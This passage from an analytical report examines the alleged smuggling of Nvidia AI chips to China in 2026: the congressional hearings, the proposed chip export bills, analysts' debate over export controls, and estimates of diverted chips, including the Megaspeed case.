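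On November 19 two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, sent Lutnick a more detailed set of questions. In the letter, which is summarized in *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony* (Mollman, 2026), they asked whether Nvidia had received nonpublic information about evidence, targets or planned enforcement, and whether Lutnick had been in touch with the company about Megaspeed. They also asked whether anyone at Commerce had objected to the role of Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and when and why the case had moved to the Justice Department.

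These are good questions because most of them could be settled with documents. An email to Nvidia about a planned enforcement action would be strong evidence of interference. A record of employees' objections to Kessler's role would at least show that the concern existed before the scandal. The joint statement Commerce and Justice had issued three days earlier left all of the questions at least partly unanswered.

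### Huang's two days of questions

Lawmakers from both parties left the closed House session of December 1 dissatisfied with Huang, but for different reasons. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the phrases he heard most often were "I do not recall" and "I don't know", according to TechSpot. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House China committee, saw some progress because he thought Huang had softened his stance on legislation against chip smuggling. Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, stressed Huang's admission that somebody had diverted chips to China.

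After releasing the transcript of Tim Teter's interview on December 7, Mast and Moolenaar said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic export compliance systems and whether Jensen Huang had told the company to take improper actions for Megaspeed and Alice Huang. The second question is much more serious, because weak compliance could result from neglect, while an instruction to help a customer under investigation would be deliberate.

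The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public for nearly four hours on December 3, much of it about the affair, CBS News reported. Warren asked whether anyone was investigating Nvidia. Huang said he did not recall federal officials questioning him about smuggling and that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. Investigators had asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, so his answer is true only if he meant requests made to him personally or did not know about that one.

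Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said Teter had testified a day earlier to having direct access to shape export control rules before Commerce issued them. Kim also said Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). Agencies often consult industry on draft rules because companies understand the products. Giving the drafts to Chinese customers is harder to defend, since it lets them stock up or rearrange their business before a rule takes effect. Kim's remark doesn't make clear which drafts he meant or whether Commerce had allowed Teter to share them.

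Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, and Warren, its senior Democrat, said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. Questioning the board about Huang's reinstatement would make sense, though the directors probably know less about individual sales than the executives do.

### The subpoena for Lutnick

Lutnick was due at a public hearing on December 10 but backed out, then offered a closed interview, according to Faisal (2026), in *Senate Votes to Subpoena Lutnick if He Skips Dec. 17 Hearing*. On the evening of December 1, ABC News' *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance* (2026) reported that Scott had threatened a subpoena. The next day the committee set a sworn, transcribed interview for December 17, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to 'clearing the air' on Nvidia on 17 December*. Later that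 day, after the White House had become involved, Lutnick committed to a public hearing on December 17.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, didn't want to rely on that promise. At the end of Huang's hearing he moved to authorize a subpoena for Lutnick, and the committee agreed by voice vote with no audible opposition. Scott can now issue it without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear. Lutnick wrote on X that he would be at the public hearing.

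A subpoena is a fairly slow way to put pressure on a cabinet secretary, because he can contest it and the administration decides whether to prosecute him for contempt. Tillis can act faster by placing holds, which are notices that a senator will object to a nomination going forward and can delay it for weeks. He told the committee that Lutnick's hesitation had "cost him two more holds for Commerce positions". Lutnick also gains little from waiting, since Democrats take control of both chambers in January and would then run the committee.

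Other lawmakers have suggested punishing the Commerce Department directly. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat who is in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds the department, said he was prepared to withhold its money. Some of his colleagues have suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick or removing him from office. A general funding cut could make slow enforcement worse, since BIS says it already has too few agents. Van Hollen could avoid that by withholding money only from Lutnick's own office.

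The White House has stood by Lutnick. An official told Mollman on December 7 that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

### Where the parties agree and differ

Members of both parties agree that smugglers are moving restricted chips to China on a large scale, that Nvidia's assurances about it were unreliable, and that Commerce took too long to act on Megaspeed. On December 6 Cotton said that something had gone "badly wrong" inside Commerce and asked why the department had acted only after the scandal broke. Van Hollen said much the same on another network that day. Lotz and Pantazi describe the scandal as one of the few issues on which Senate Republicans have broadly defied Trump.

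Members of Congress disagree about how much Trump is to blame. Cotton argued in his 2025 letter that smuggling "undermines the President", and Banks says his bill would reinforce Trump's policy. Warren, Schumer and Kim have treated Trump's dealings with Xi and Jensen Huang as part of the problem. This disagreement could matter if the inquiry reaches the White House, although Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) linked to a report that Cotton would continue the inquiry even if it implicated Trump.

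Warren and Banks also seem to want different policies on legal sales. Warren summed up the three bills as an instruction not to send chips to China. Banks's office says his bill writes Trump's current controls into law, and those controls allow H200 sales case by case. Both can support the same text because it bans Nvidia's best chips and makes it harder to sell the rest. They may disagree again once BIS starts sending Congress applications for H200 licenses.

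### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House, 2025) is the bill that deals most directly with smuggling. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with Democrat Bill Foster of Illinois and six others. The eight sponsors were split evenly between the parties. Cotton leads the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

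The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote and says the indictment gave the bill "new urgency". Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives a count of 42–0, so perhaps the committee held both kinds of vote. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast argued that a country that exports advanced chips needs to be confident that the Chinese military won't get them. His argument supports checking exports rather than ending them, so it could appeal even to members who want Nvidia to sell more abroad.

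The committee's version would give Commerce a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether anyone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible at enactment. Rehman (2026) quotes this language in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and points out that Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including location checks and periodic audits of the buyer's site.

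The Chip Security Act does not necessarily require tracking. Warren said at the hearing that any exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", but Commerce could satisfy the committee's text by requiring inventories instead. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) also lists legal attestations, meaning signed promises, among the possible mechanisms. An attestation alone would hardly count as reliable verification, because a smuggler's promise is worthless. Still, members who want tracking would be safer if they wrote it into the bill.

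Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also argues that the bill should require random or short-notice inspections, because regular ones give smugglers time to move things. Rehman's other criticism is that the deadlines are longer than in the original version, perhaps because of pressure from the semiconductor industry. This matters less than it seems, because Commerce can act before a deadline, though its record on Megaspeed gives Congress little reason to expect that it will.

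The budget office expects the bill to cost BIS about $12 million through 2031, for ten more employees at $240,000 a year each. It assumes they would write regulations, process applications, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Ten people would be very few if BIS chooses audits, because data centers around the world hold these chips and someone has to review the audit results. The estimate makes more sense if exporters do the checking and BIS reads their reports. Companies that don't need a license would have to provide information when Commerce asks for it, and the office puts their costs below $214 million a year, the threshold for an expensive private-sector mandate.

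### The AI OVERWATCH Act and congressional review

Banks introduced the Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* on April 30, 2026, with Warren, Cotton, Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada. The bill would limit what BIS can license and give Congress time to object before BIS approves a sale.

It does this by defining two groups of data center chips. A "covered" chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or meets other tests based on density or the speed of its memory and connections. A "restricted" chip is a covered chip with a TPP of at least 21,000 or a very high density. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it is covered but not restricted. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, is restricted because its TPP is about 36,000.

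The bill lowers the threshold for restricted chips to a TPP of 4,800 for chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. Nvidia could apply to sell China the old H200, but a new chip with the same speed would count as restricted. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips for China to fit under earlier limits, and this clause would largely stop it from doing so again.

BIS would have to send the application and proposed license for a covered chip to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving the license. The wait would be 60 days for applications sent between July 10 and September 7, when Congress is usually away. BIS would have to name the buyer and the quantity, and certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports or will support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber operations.

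Officials would find it difficult to give that certification for a university with military laboratories, but easier for a commercial cloud company, even if the company later resold the chips to such a university. They also depend on what the intelligence agencies know and share, and the Megaspeed case suggests that Commerce can be slow to act on other departments' warnings.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 30 days in the December version as a window for Congress to block licenses. That would probably be hard, because since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress has generally been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a bill or joint resolution, which the president can veto. To stop a sale that Trump wanted, members would therefore need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Publicity is a more realistic form of pressure,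 because a company might withdraw an application if it expects senators to name its customer on television.

The bill was harsher when introduced than the version now under discussion. It would have terminated existing licenses for sales of covered chips to China. It would then have required BIS to deny every new application within one business day, until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". Banks's summary of the July version, reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), mentions the strategy but not the cancellations or automatic denials. Negotiators had also shortened the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report reprinted by Senator Banks's office.

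The administration already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, so the ban would not at first change what Nvidia can ship. But it would stop Trump from offering those chips to Xi in a trade deal. If Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the 18 months would run until about the end of June 2028.

Some of the lawmakers who support the bill also accuse Commerce of mishandling Megaspeed, yet the bill would make a Commerce official responsible for the certifications: the under secretary who runs BIS, currently Kessler. The original text partly addresses this by requiring BIS to coordinate with the other agencies on the government's export policy committee and to get a majority of that committee to agree before changing the technical limits. Commerce would then have to share authority, which Treasury Secretary Bessent had complained it alone held when he said it "has the pen".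 None of the bills' published summaries mention a deadline for adding a suspicious company to the Entity List, although lawmakers have complained most about delays in that step.

### Remote access and chipmaking equipment

The December version of the AI OVERWATCH Act also addresses Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backs this provision, according to Faisal. The provision overlaps with the rule BIS issued in November, though it is unclear whether it uses the same threshold or the same exception for recommendation software.

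Even a law identical to the existing BIS rule would make a difference, because BIS couldn't suspend it during trade talks with China unless the law let it waive the requirement. Congress could also settle whether renting out computing power under future contracts requires a license.

The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Banks said Ricketts, Cotton and McCormick all have export control legislation in the defense bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Since Cotton leads on chip security and McCormick on remote access, Ricketts's contribution is presumably the MATCH Act.

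Negotiators softened the MATCH Act's ban on servicing restricted machines in China, and companies would now need US permission instead. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so it has much more at stake than Nvidia does in the Blackwell ban. The bill would not help catch smugglers. If it works, Chinese companies will have fewer domestic chips to buy, and smuggled chips could become more valuable.

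### The defense bill

Supporters chose to put chip legislation in the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A standalone chip bill can wait indefinitely for floor time, and one senator can slow it down. As part of the defense bill, it passes unless opponents get it removed during negotiations.

The Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but Nvidia's allies got it removed from the final defense bill in 2025. Nvidia had lobbied for the removal, and the White House supported the company. The administration later put the bill's main principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 exports, so Nvidia's victory was only partial. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired "dozens of lobbyists" against his bill. "And now you're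 saying you're for it?" he asked. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

The Senate's July 2026 draft already contained all three current bills, which faced significant opposition in the technology industry at the time. Scott first endorsed the chip measures on December 3, shortly before he opened Huang's hearing. Scott's was the last approval the bills needed from lawmakers, according to Faisal, and leaders in both chambers had already agreed to include them. The final text was due within days, and as of December 7 neither chamber was known to have voted on it.

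Nvidia has opposed the chip provisions more firmly in private lobbying than in its recent public remarks. Mills reported at the end of September that Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor in AI chips, were asking the administration to remove or weaken them. But Nvidia had privately told Foster that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were technically doable, according to a November MIT Technology Review report summarized by Newsroom America. The company now promotes its own tracking software to customers and requires some of them to use it, so it would have trouble arguing that tracking can't work. It has more reason to resist the AI OVERWATCH Act, which could reduce its sales, although it has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s there under license.

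The White House had taken no public position on the three bills by July, and none has become known since. Its record on such measures is mixed. It helped remove the GAIN AI Act but later adopted similar conditions, and officials in the National Security Council and Treasury wrote the November rule on remote access. Huizenga says his Chip Security Act supports the administration's AI Action Plan. The AI OVERWATCH Act would be harder for Trump to accept because it would limit his options in negotiations with Xi.

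Banks has also appealed to public opinion, telling a defense forum in California after the hearing that more than 60% of Americans believe the country shouldn't send its best chips to China. Support was slightly lower in the survey released for the forum, where 57% favored strictly limiting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed it. A larger share, 64%, thought chip trade policy should put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad.

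If negotiators drop the provisions again, supporters can reintroduce them in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Democrats would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

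## What analysts and commentators concluded

Almost every member of Congress who spoke about chip smuggling wanted tighter controls, but opinion outside Congress was more divided. Some analysts think export controls are working and need better enforcement, while others think they leak and mainly push China to make its own chips. Others worry less about smuggling than about what Chinese companies can do legally, such as renting chips in Malaysia. There is good evidence that China is short of advanced chips, but it is much less clear that more American sales would have slowed its chipmaking, because Beijing has been discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips.

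### Reactions to the C4ADS report

Ferreira's article in Tom's Hardware seems to be the only published commentary on *Covert Compute*. Its subheading reads, "Much to the surprise of absolutely no-one."

That reaction was fair, because similar evidence was already public. In June, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Costello traced a network of 374 companies, including shell companies, through which the People's Liberation Army kept acquiring A100s, H100s, A800s and H800s. Many of the notices named the Nvidia product and appeared on the military's own procurement channels. WireScreen profits if people think such records are worth searching, but C4ADS and Reuters have found similar purchases.

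Most of the other commentary on diversion came in November, after Jensen Huang resigned, and much of it was about who was to blame. In *Never mind the affair*, Laidlaw (2026) argued that the chips in China were a bigger story than Huang's private life. In *Nvidia degrades U.S. national security as Chinese military snags its chips*, Tian (2026) wrote that Nvidia had a record of serious security problems even apart from Megaspeed. In *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, Geraghty (2026) argued that the law required Nvidia to know its buyers, despite what Huang's supporters claimed. That is too broad as a general claim, because a seller only has to inquire when there is a red flag, but it is fairer for Megaspeed.

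The Wall Street Journal's editorial board wrote about "failing" export controls and called Chinese access to the chips a good subject for Congress to investigate, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Like most of the November commentators, the board seems to have assumed that the controls were worth having.

### The case for better enforcement

David Feith argued for the export controls in detailed testimony on June 11 (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). He is a fellow at the Hudson Institute and a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, so he has some stake in the policy's reputation. He argues that computing power is likely to decide the AI competition, that the United States and its allies have far more of it than China, and that the controls are a large part of the reason.

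According to Feith, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the main Chinese designer. He cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. He adds that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint.

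The gap may also be growing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei's output will rise from 800,000 chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%, because Nvidia is also selling more chips and making each one faster.

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's shows how far behind Huawei is, but not how short of chips China is, because China also obtains Nvidia's chips. Feith cites the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. He treats this as a reason for more enforcement, but he also counts smuggling among the signs of "a policy that is biting". Smuggling is only partly convincing evidence of that. Companies wouldn't pay smugglers for chips they could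 easily buy legally, but smuggling would also be common if the controls were easy to evade. A large price premium would be better evidence of scarcity, but Feith doesn't give one. Costello concluded more cautiously that the controls had caused friction and shortages without stopping the Chinese military from getting the chips.

Another objection comes from a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, who attributes the American bills to anxiety about strong Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3. But if Chinese developers trained these models on smuggled Nvidia chips, the models' success is an argument for tighter enforcement. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes financing filings according to which Moonshot, which makes Kimi, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers belonged to a drone distributor, which had bought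 them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

Supporters of enforcement criticize how the government has done it. Feith said in June that additions to the Entity List were on track to be the fewest in a decade. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the December hearings exposed the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) calls for investigators to establish exactly how many chips went to which data centers, which Huang could not or would not tell senators.

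McGuire also notes that Megaspeed changed owners just before Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider. A new company in Singapore replaced Alice Huang's holding company only three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese-owned buyers abroad. The timing is more suspicious than Megaspeed's lack of revenue, because the new rules depended on where a buyer's owner was headquartered.

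Better enforcement would also need the president's support. When Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the Journal's editorial board wrote that Trump was "signaling that export controls are notional" (quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia and Trump’s State Capitalism*, 2026). "Notional" is too strong, since BIS blacklisted Megaspeed the same day and had issued its remote-access rule a week earlier. But both measures followed a scandal, and Trump, who has publicly defended Huang, may lose interest in enforcement once it fades.

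Feith does not say in his testimony what evidence would change his mind. He suggests that China had received no H200s by April because Beijing may be forcing companies to use Huawei's chips, or because the companies may be waiting for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other means. Any of these is possible, but the first is close to what opponents of the controls would expect. The forecast for Huawei is easier to test. If Huawei produced 10% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, the forecast would be wrong by a factor of five.

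### The case for regulated sales

Opponents of the controls think that removing foreign competition speeds up Chinese chipmaking. Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but some people outside the company make it too. Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, complains in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the scandal has crowded out the question of whether the controls are wise. He denies that AI is a weapon or that its development is a race, and he thinks American companies gained their lead through open markets. He also suspects that a few large American companies lobby for the controls to protect themselves from foreign competitors.

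Mueller points out that Beijing wants to be self-sufficient in chips and launched a $47 billion fund for the industry in May 2024. But Chinese companies had been willing customers of Nvidia, and he argues that by cutting them off, Washington is helping the Chinese Communist Party reach self-sufficiency.

Munchau (2026) adds in *Why America can’t keep China down* that nobody can ban the export of knowledge, especially after Western universities have trained so many Chinese scientists and engineers.

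Market figures seem to support them. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers had 41% of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen to 55% from about 95% in 2022. Imran Khalid's *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026) cites the growing maturity of China's chipmaking equipment industry and Huawei's plans for new factories in Shenzhen.

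This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nvidia was bound to lose market share when the US government banned its best products, and 41% of a market short of chips may still be a small number of chips. The Shenzhen factories are meant to use a 7-nanometer process, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as the limit Chinese manufacturers are struggling to get past. More factories of that kind would increase China's supply of chips without improving their quality.

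Feith also disputes that the controls caused the push for self-sufficiency. China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls, and its chip plans predate the recent restrictions. Mueller's own example, the 2024 fund, supports Feith here, because it is the third in a series that began in 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips.

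Both sides may be partly right because they are often talking about different controls. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, more revenue and more engineers working with its software. Restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can get made and how good they are. For now production seems to be the bottleneck, so extra customers don't help Huawei much. Those customers would help far more if China learned to make the machines itself, which is why Khalid's evidence about equipment matters more than the market shares.

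Comparisons with older technologies add little to the case against the controls. Mueller recalls that the United States tried to restrict encryption exports in the 1990s and gave up, and Munchau mentions the spread of the atom bomb. But anyone can copy encryption software, while making an advanced chip requires an expensive factory with machines that only a few companies can build. In that respect, chips are closer to the bomb, which few countries have built.

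Regulated sales have been tried only on a small scale since the US government began to allow H200 exports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites estimates that the policy would let China buy almost a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips its own factories would make this year. Critics could reasonably question letting China buy so much more computing power than it could produce, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have arrived, or 4% of what the policy would allow. So far the sales have not flooded China with chips, and they can't have done much to keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia either.

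Mueller is more persuasive about the burden of the controls. He argues that they can't work without "dragging ever-expanding parts of the digital economy" into them. BIS has already extended the chip controls to Chinese-owned companies abroad and to large rentals, and Congress may soon restrict more foreign-made machines. Supporters can reply that each step closed a known gap. Still, a policy that needs a new extension every year or two is more burdensome than it first appeared.

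### China's official position

The Chinese government rejects the controls altogether and has avoided discussing particular cases of diversion. On November 12, reporters asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about the H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought. She said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that Mao also said Washington was using the spying claims about Huang as a pretext for a technological "blockade".

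After BIS issued the remote-access rule, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He said it interfered with normal trade between China and other countries and contradicted what the two governments had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Along with its threat of countermeasures, the Commerce Ministry said it still hoped for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets are state media, so their reports are reliable evidence of the official position but not of officials' private views.

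Mao did not deny the purchase and had little reason to, since buying the chips is legal in China. Beijing tells its companies not to buy the chips, yet objects to losing access to them. These positions are compatible, because a government building up its own industry would want to decide for itself when to stop importing. Feith treats China's complaints as a sign that the controls hurt, but they are weak evidence, because governments routinely protest trade restrictions, even ones that do little damage.

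### Legal access and Chinese-owned companies

Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally, so better policing could not have stopped them. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". He uses Megaspeed as an example of both routes, but finds stronger evidence that it rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies than that it smuggled any. Alibaba also reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and Grunewald notes that it looks almost as if Alibaba owned the chips.

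Some Chinese companies can get the chips without renting from a foreign company. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. They also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the chips that reach China. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells chip-tracking data, and they share much of their evidence on this only with subscribers.

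CBS News described Aivres as Chinese-owned, but the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held only 33% of it, according to Asia Times, which is too little for the suspended affiliates rule to apply. The Journal also reported that some Aivres servers were diverted to China after they reached Southeast Asia. A server can therefore leave California legally and later be smuggled, so treating legal access and smuggling as separate problems can be misleading.

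Culper Research, an investment firm, combined the two in a report on Nvidia in May 2026. According to Benzinga, it alleged that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Culper was a short seller and stood to profit if Nvidia's share price fell. The shares were up 2.66% on the day Benzinga published its article. Culper wrote that Megaspeed's balance sheet had grown from $33 million to $3 billion in a year, and McGuire gives the same starting figure. Culper also alleged that Alibaba was secretly financing Megaspeed, which later reports of the loan partly support. Neither detail confirms the 20% figure, which mixes legal and illegal business and so doesn't show how much of Nvidia's revenue came from smuggled chips.

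The available estimates give reason to doubt that legal access matters more than smuggling. If smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power, and smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half, then rented chips account for the smaller share. This comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different periods and may define the total differently.

Rented chips are also easier to take away, because a data center in Johor can cut off a customer in Shenzhen, whereas the US government can't recover a server from a Chinese laboratory. That advantage disappears if the data center doesn't know or doesn't care who the customer is. Munchau thinks it is absurd to try to control the cloud when people can hide their identity so easily online. This may be true of small accounts, but a customer renting a thousand H100s has to negotiate a contract and pay large bills. It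 would probably need a front company to stay hidden, and investigators can look into front companies.

The answer also depends on whether the concern is military or commercial use. A Chinese military laboratory would probably not want to run secret work on a foreign company's servers, and Costello's records show military buyers acquiring the chips themselves. Smuggling and resale inside China are therefore probably the main concern with military use. A commercial developer training a large model needs thousands of chips and has less to hide, so it can rent them more easily.

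The November rule has persuaded some of these commentators that Washington is at last dealing with the problem. Stuttaford (2026), in *Nvidia*, welcomed the plan for tighter limits on remote use as overdue but wondered whether Beijing would retaliate. McGuire says the rule closes a major loophole, though he describes it as a ban on large rentals rather than a license requirement. He also says a gap remains for Chinese-owned companies in the United States.

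## How many restricted chips reach China

Epoch AI's central estimate is that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, or about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. In October 2026 Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Both claims can be right, because Epoch AI estimates that the same chips provide only about 3% of the world's AI computing power. But its estimate of the smuggled total has a very wide range, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

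There are four main kinds of evidence, and each misses a different part of the trade:

- Procurement records name the buyer and often the chip, price and date. They leave out private companies, which don't have to publish their purchases, and they rarely show how a chip entered China.
- Customs data cover private companies too, but they miss misdeclared goods and don't show what happened to a shipment after it cleared customs.
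- Indictments give specific quantities, because investigators can demand records. They appear long after the event, the allegations may be wrong, and they only cover schemes that somebody caught.
- Comparisons of a company's imports with the chips in its data centers can reveal a gap even if nobody has caught a smuggler. They can't show where the missing chips went.

### Purchases by Chinese institutions

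*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) helps explain why a count of named chips will be too low. In the 3,800 procurement records it draws on, American processors were often disguised inside servers described as "domestic". Military buyers also increasingly relied on intermediaries and on companies that rent out computing power. The buyers included operational and cyber warfare units as well as blacklisted defense institutions. WireScreen's public summary shows how widespread the buying was, but it gives no total number of chips and so doesn't show how much computing power the military obtained.

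Reuters published more detail from its 26 records. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the blacklisted university in Xi'an, bought its two H200s for its management school from Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). It also rented Nvidia chips from Chinese companies under five contracts. In January its cybersecurity school awarded two seven-month contracts, at about 441,000 yuan each, for access to servers with eight H200s. If each contract covered one server, the seven months' rent was about an eighth of what eight H200s would have cost at the price the management school paid. In April another institute at the university rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids.

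The January rentals may be better evidence of diversion than the October purchase, which could have been a resale of licensed chips. China had received no licensed H200s by April, according to Feith's Senate testimony, so any H200 running there in January had probably arrived without a license. But a Chinese supplier could have rented out servers that were in another country.

Renting also makes the chips harder to count. Several customers can use the same server in turn, and a university that rents chips leaves no purchase record.

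CNN counted six blacklisted universities as buyers but did not count chips. According to Political Wire, the two that bought most recently are known for their ties to the military. Northwestern Polytechnical may be one of those two, so CNN's findings probably overlap with Reuters'.

These studies leave little doubt that blacklisted institutions can get restricted chips, but the quantities are small. Reuters found Northwestern Polytechnical buying or renting about 60 chips in total.

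### Megaspeed's missing chips

Bloomberg looked for diversion on a much larger scale by comparing Megaspeed's imports with the hardware in its data centers. The company imported at least 136,000 GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg passages quoted by Epoch AI. It had not catalogued the other 50,000 or so, about 37% of the imports. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

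Stanciuc describes the gap differently, as chips that Nvidia's partners had sold to Megaspeed but that were missing from the count Nvidia gave US officials. In that case, Nvidia may not have known about the 50,000 chips, whereas if they were missing from the data centers, somebody may have moved them.

Part of the gap could also have an innocent explanation. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 alone, and it would have needed time to install them. If Bloomberg's import total includes these chips and Nvidia counted earlier, they explain about a third of the gap. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, so this would fit Epoch AI's remark that the missing chips seem to be mostly Blackwells.

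Nvidia's assurances do little to settle the matter. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had checked more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it didn't say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia had told Washington that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

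Even a careful inspection shows only where the chips were that day. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions cases in which smugglers removed processors from servers after an inspection. It also mentions an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centers in Southeast Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward.

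On this evidence, the number of chips diverted through Megaspeed could be anywhere from zero to 50,000. Zero became less likely on December 8, when US prosecutors charged three technology executives over an alleged smuggling scheme involving the company (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

### Hardware found in China

Loan documents are better evidence that chips arrived, because borrowers sometimes identify the exact machine they offer as security. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg reporters entered the rack's serial number into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte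 declined to say who first bought the rack, and it is unclear how it got to Shanghai.

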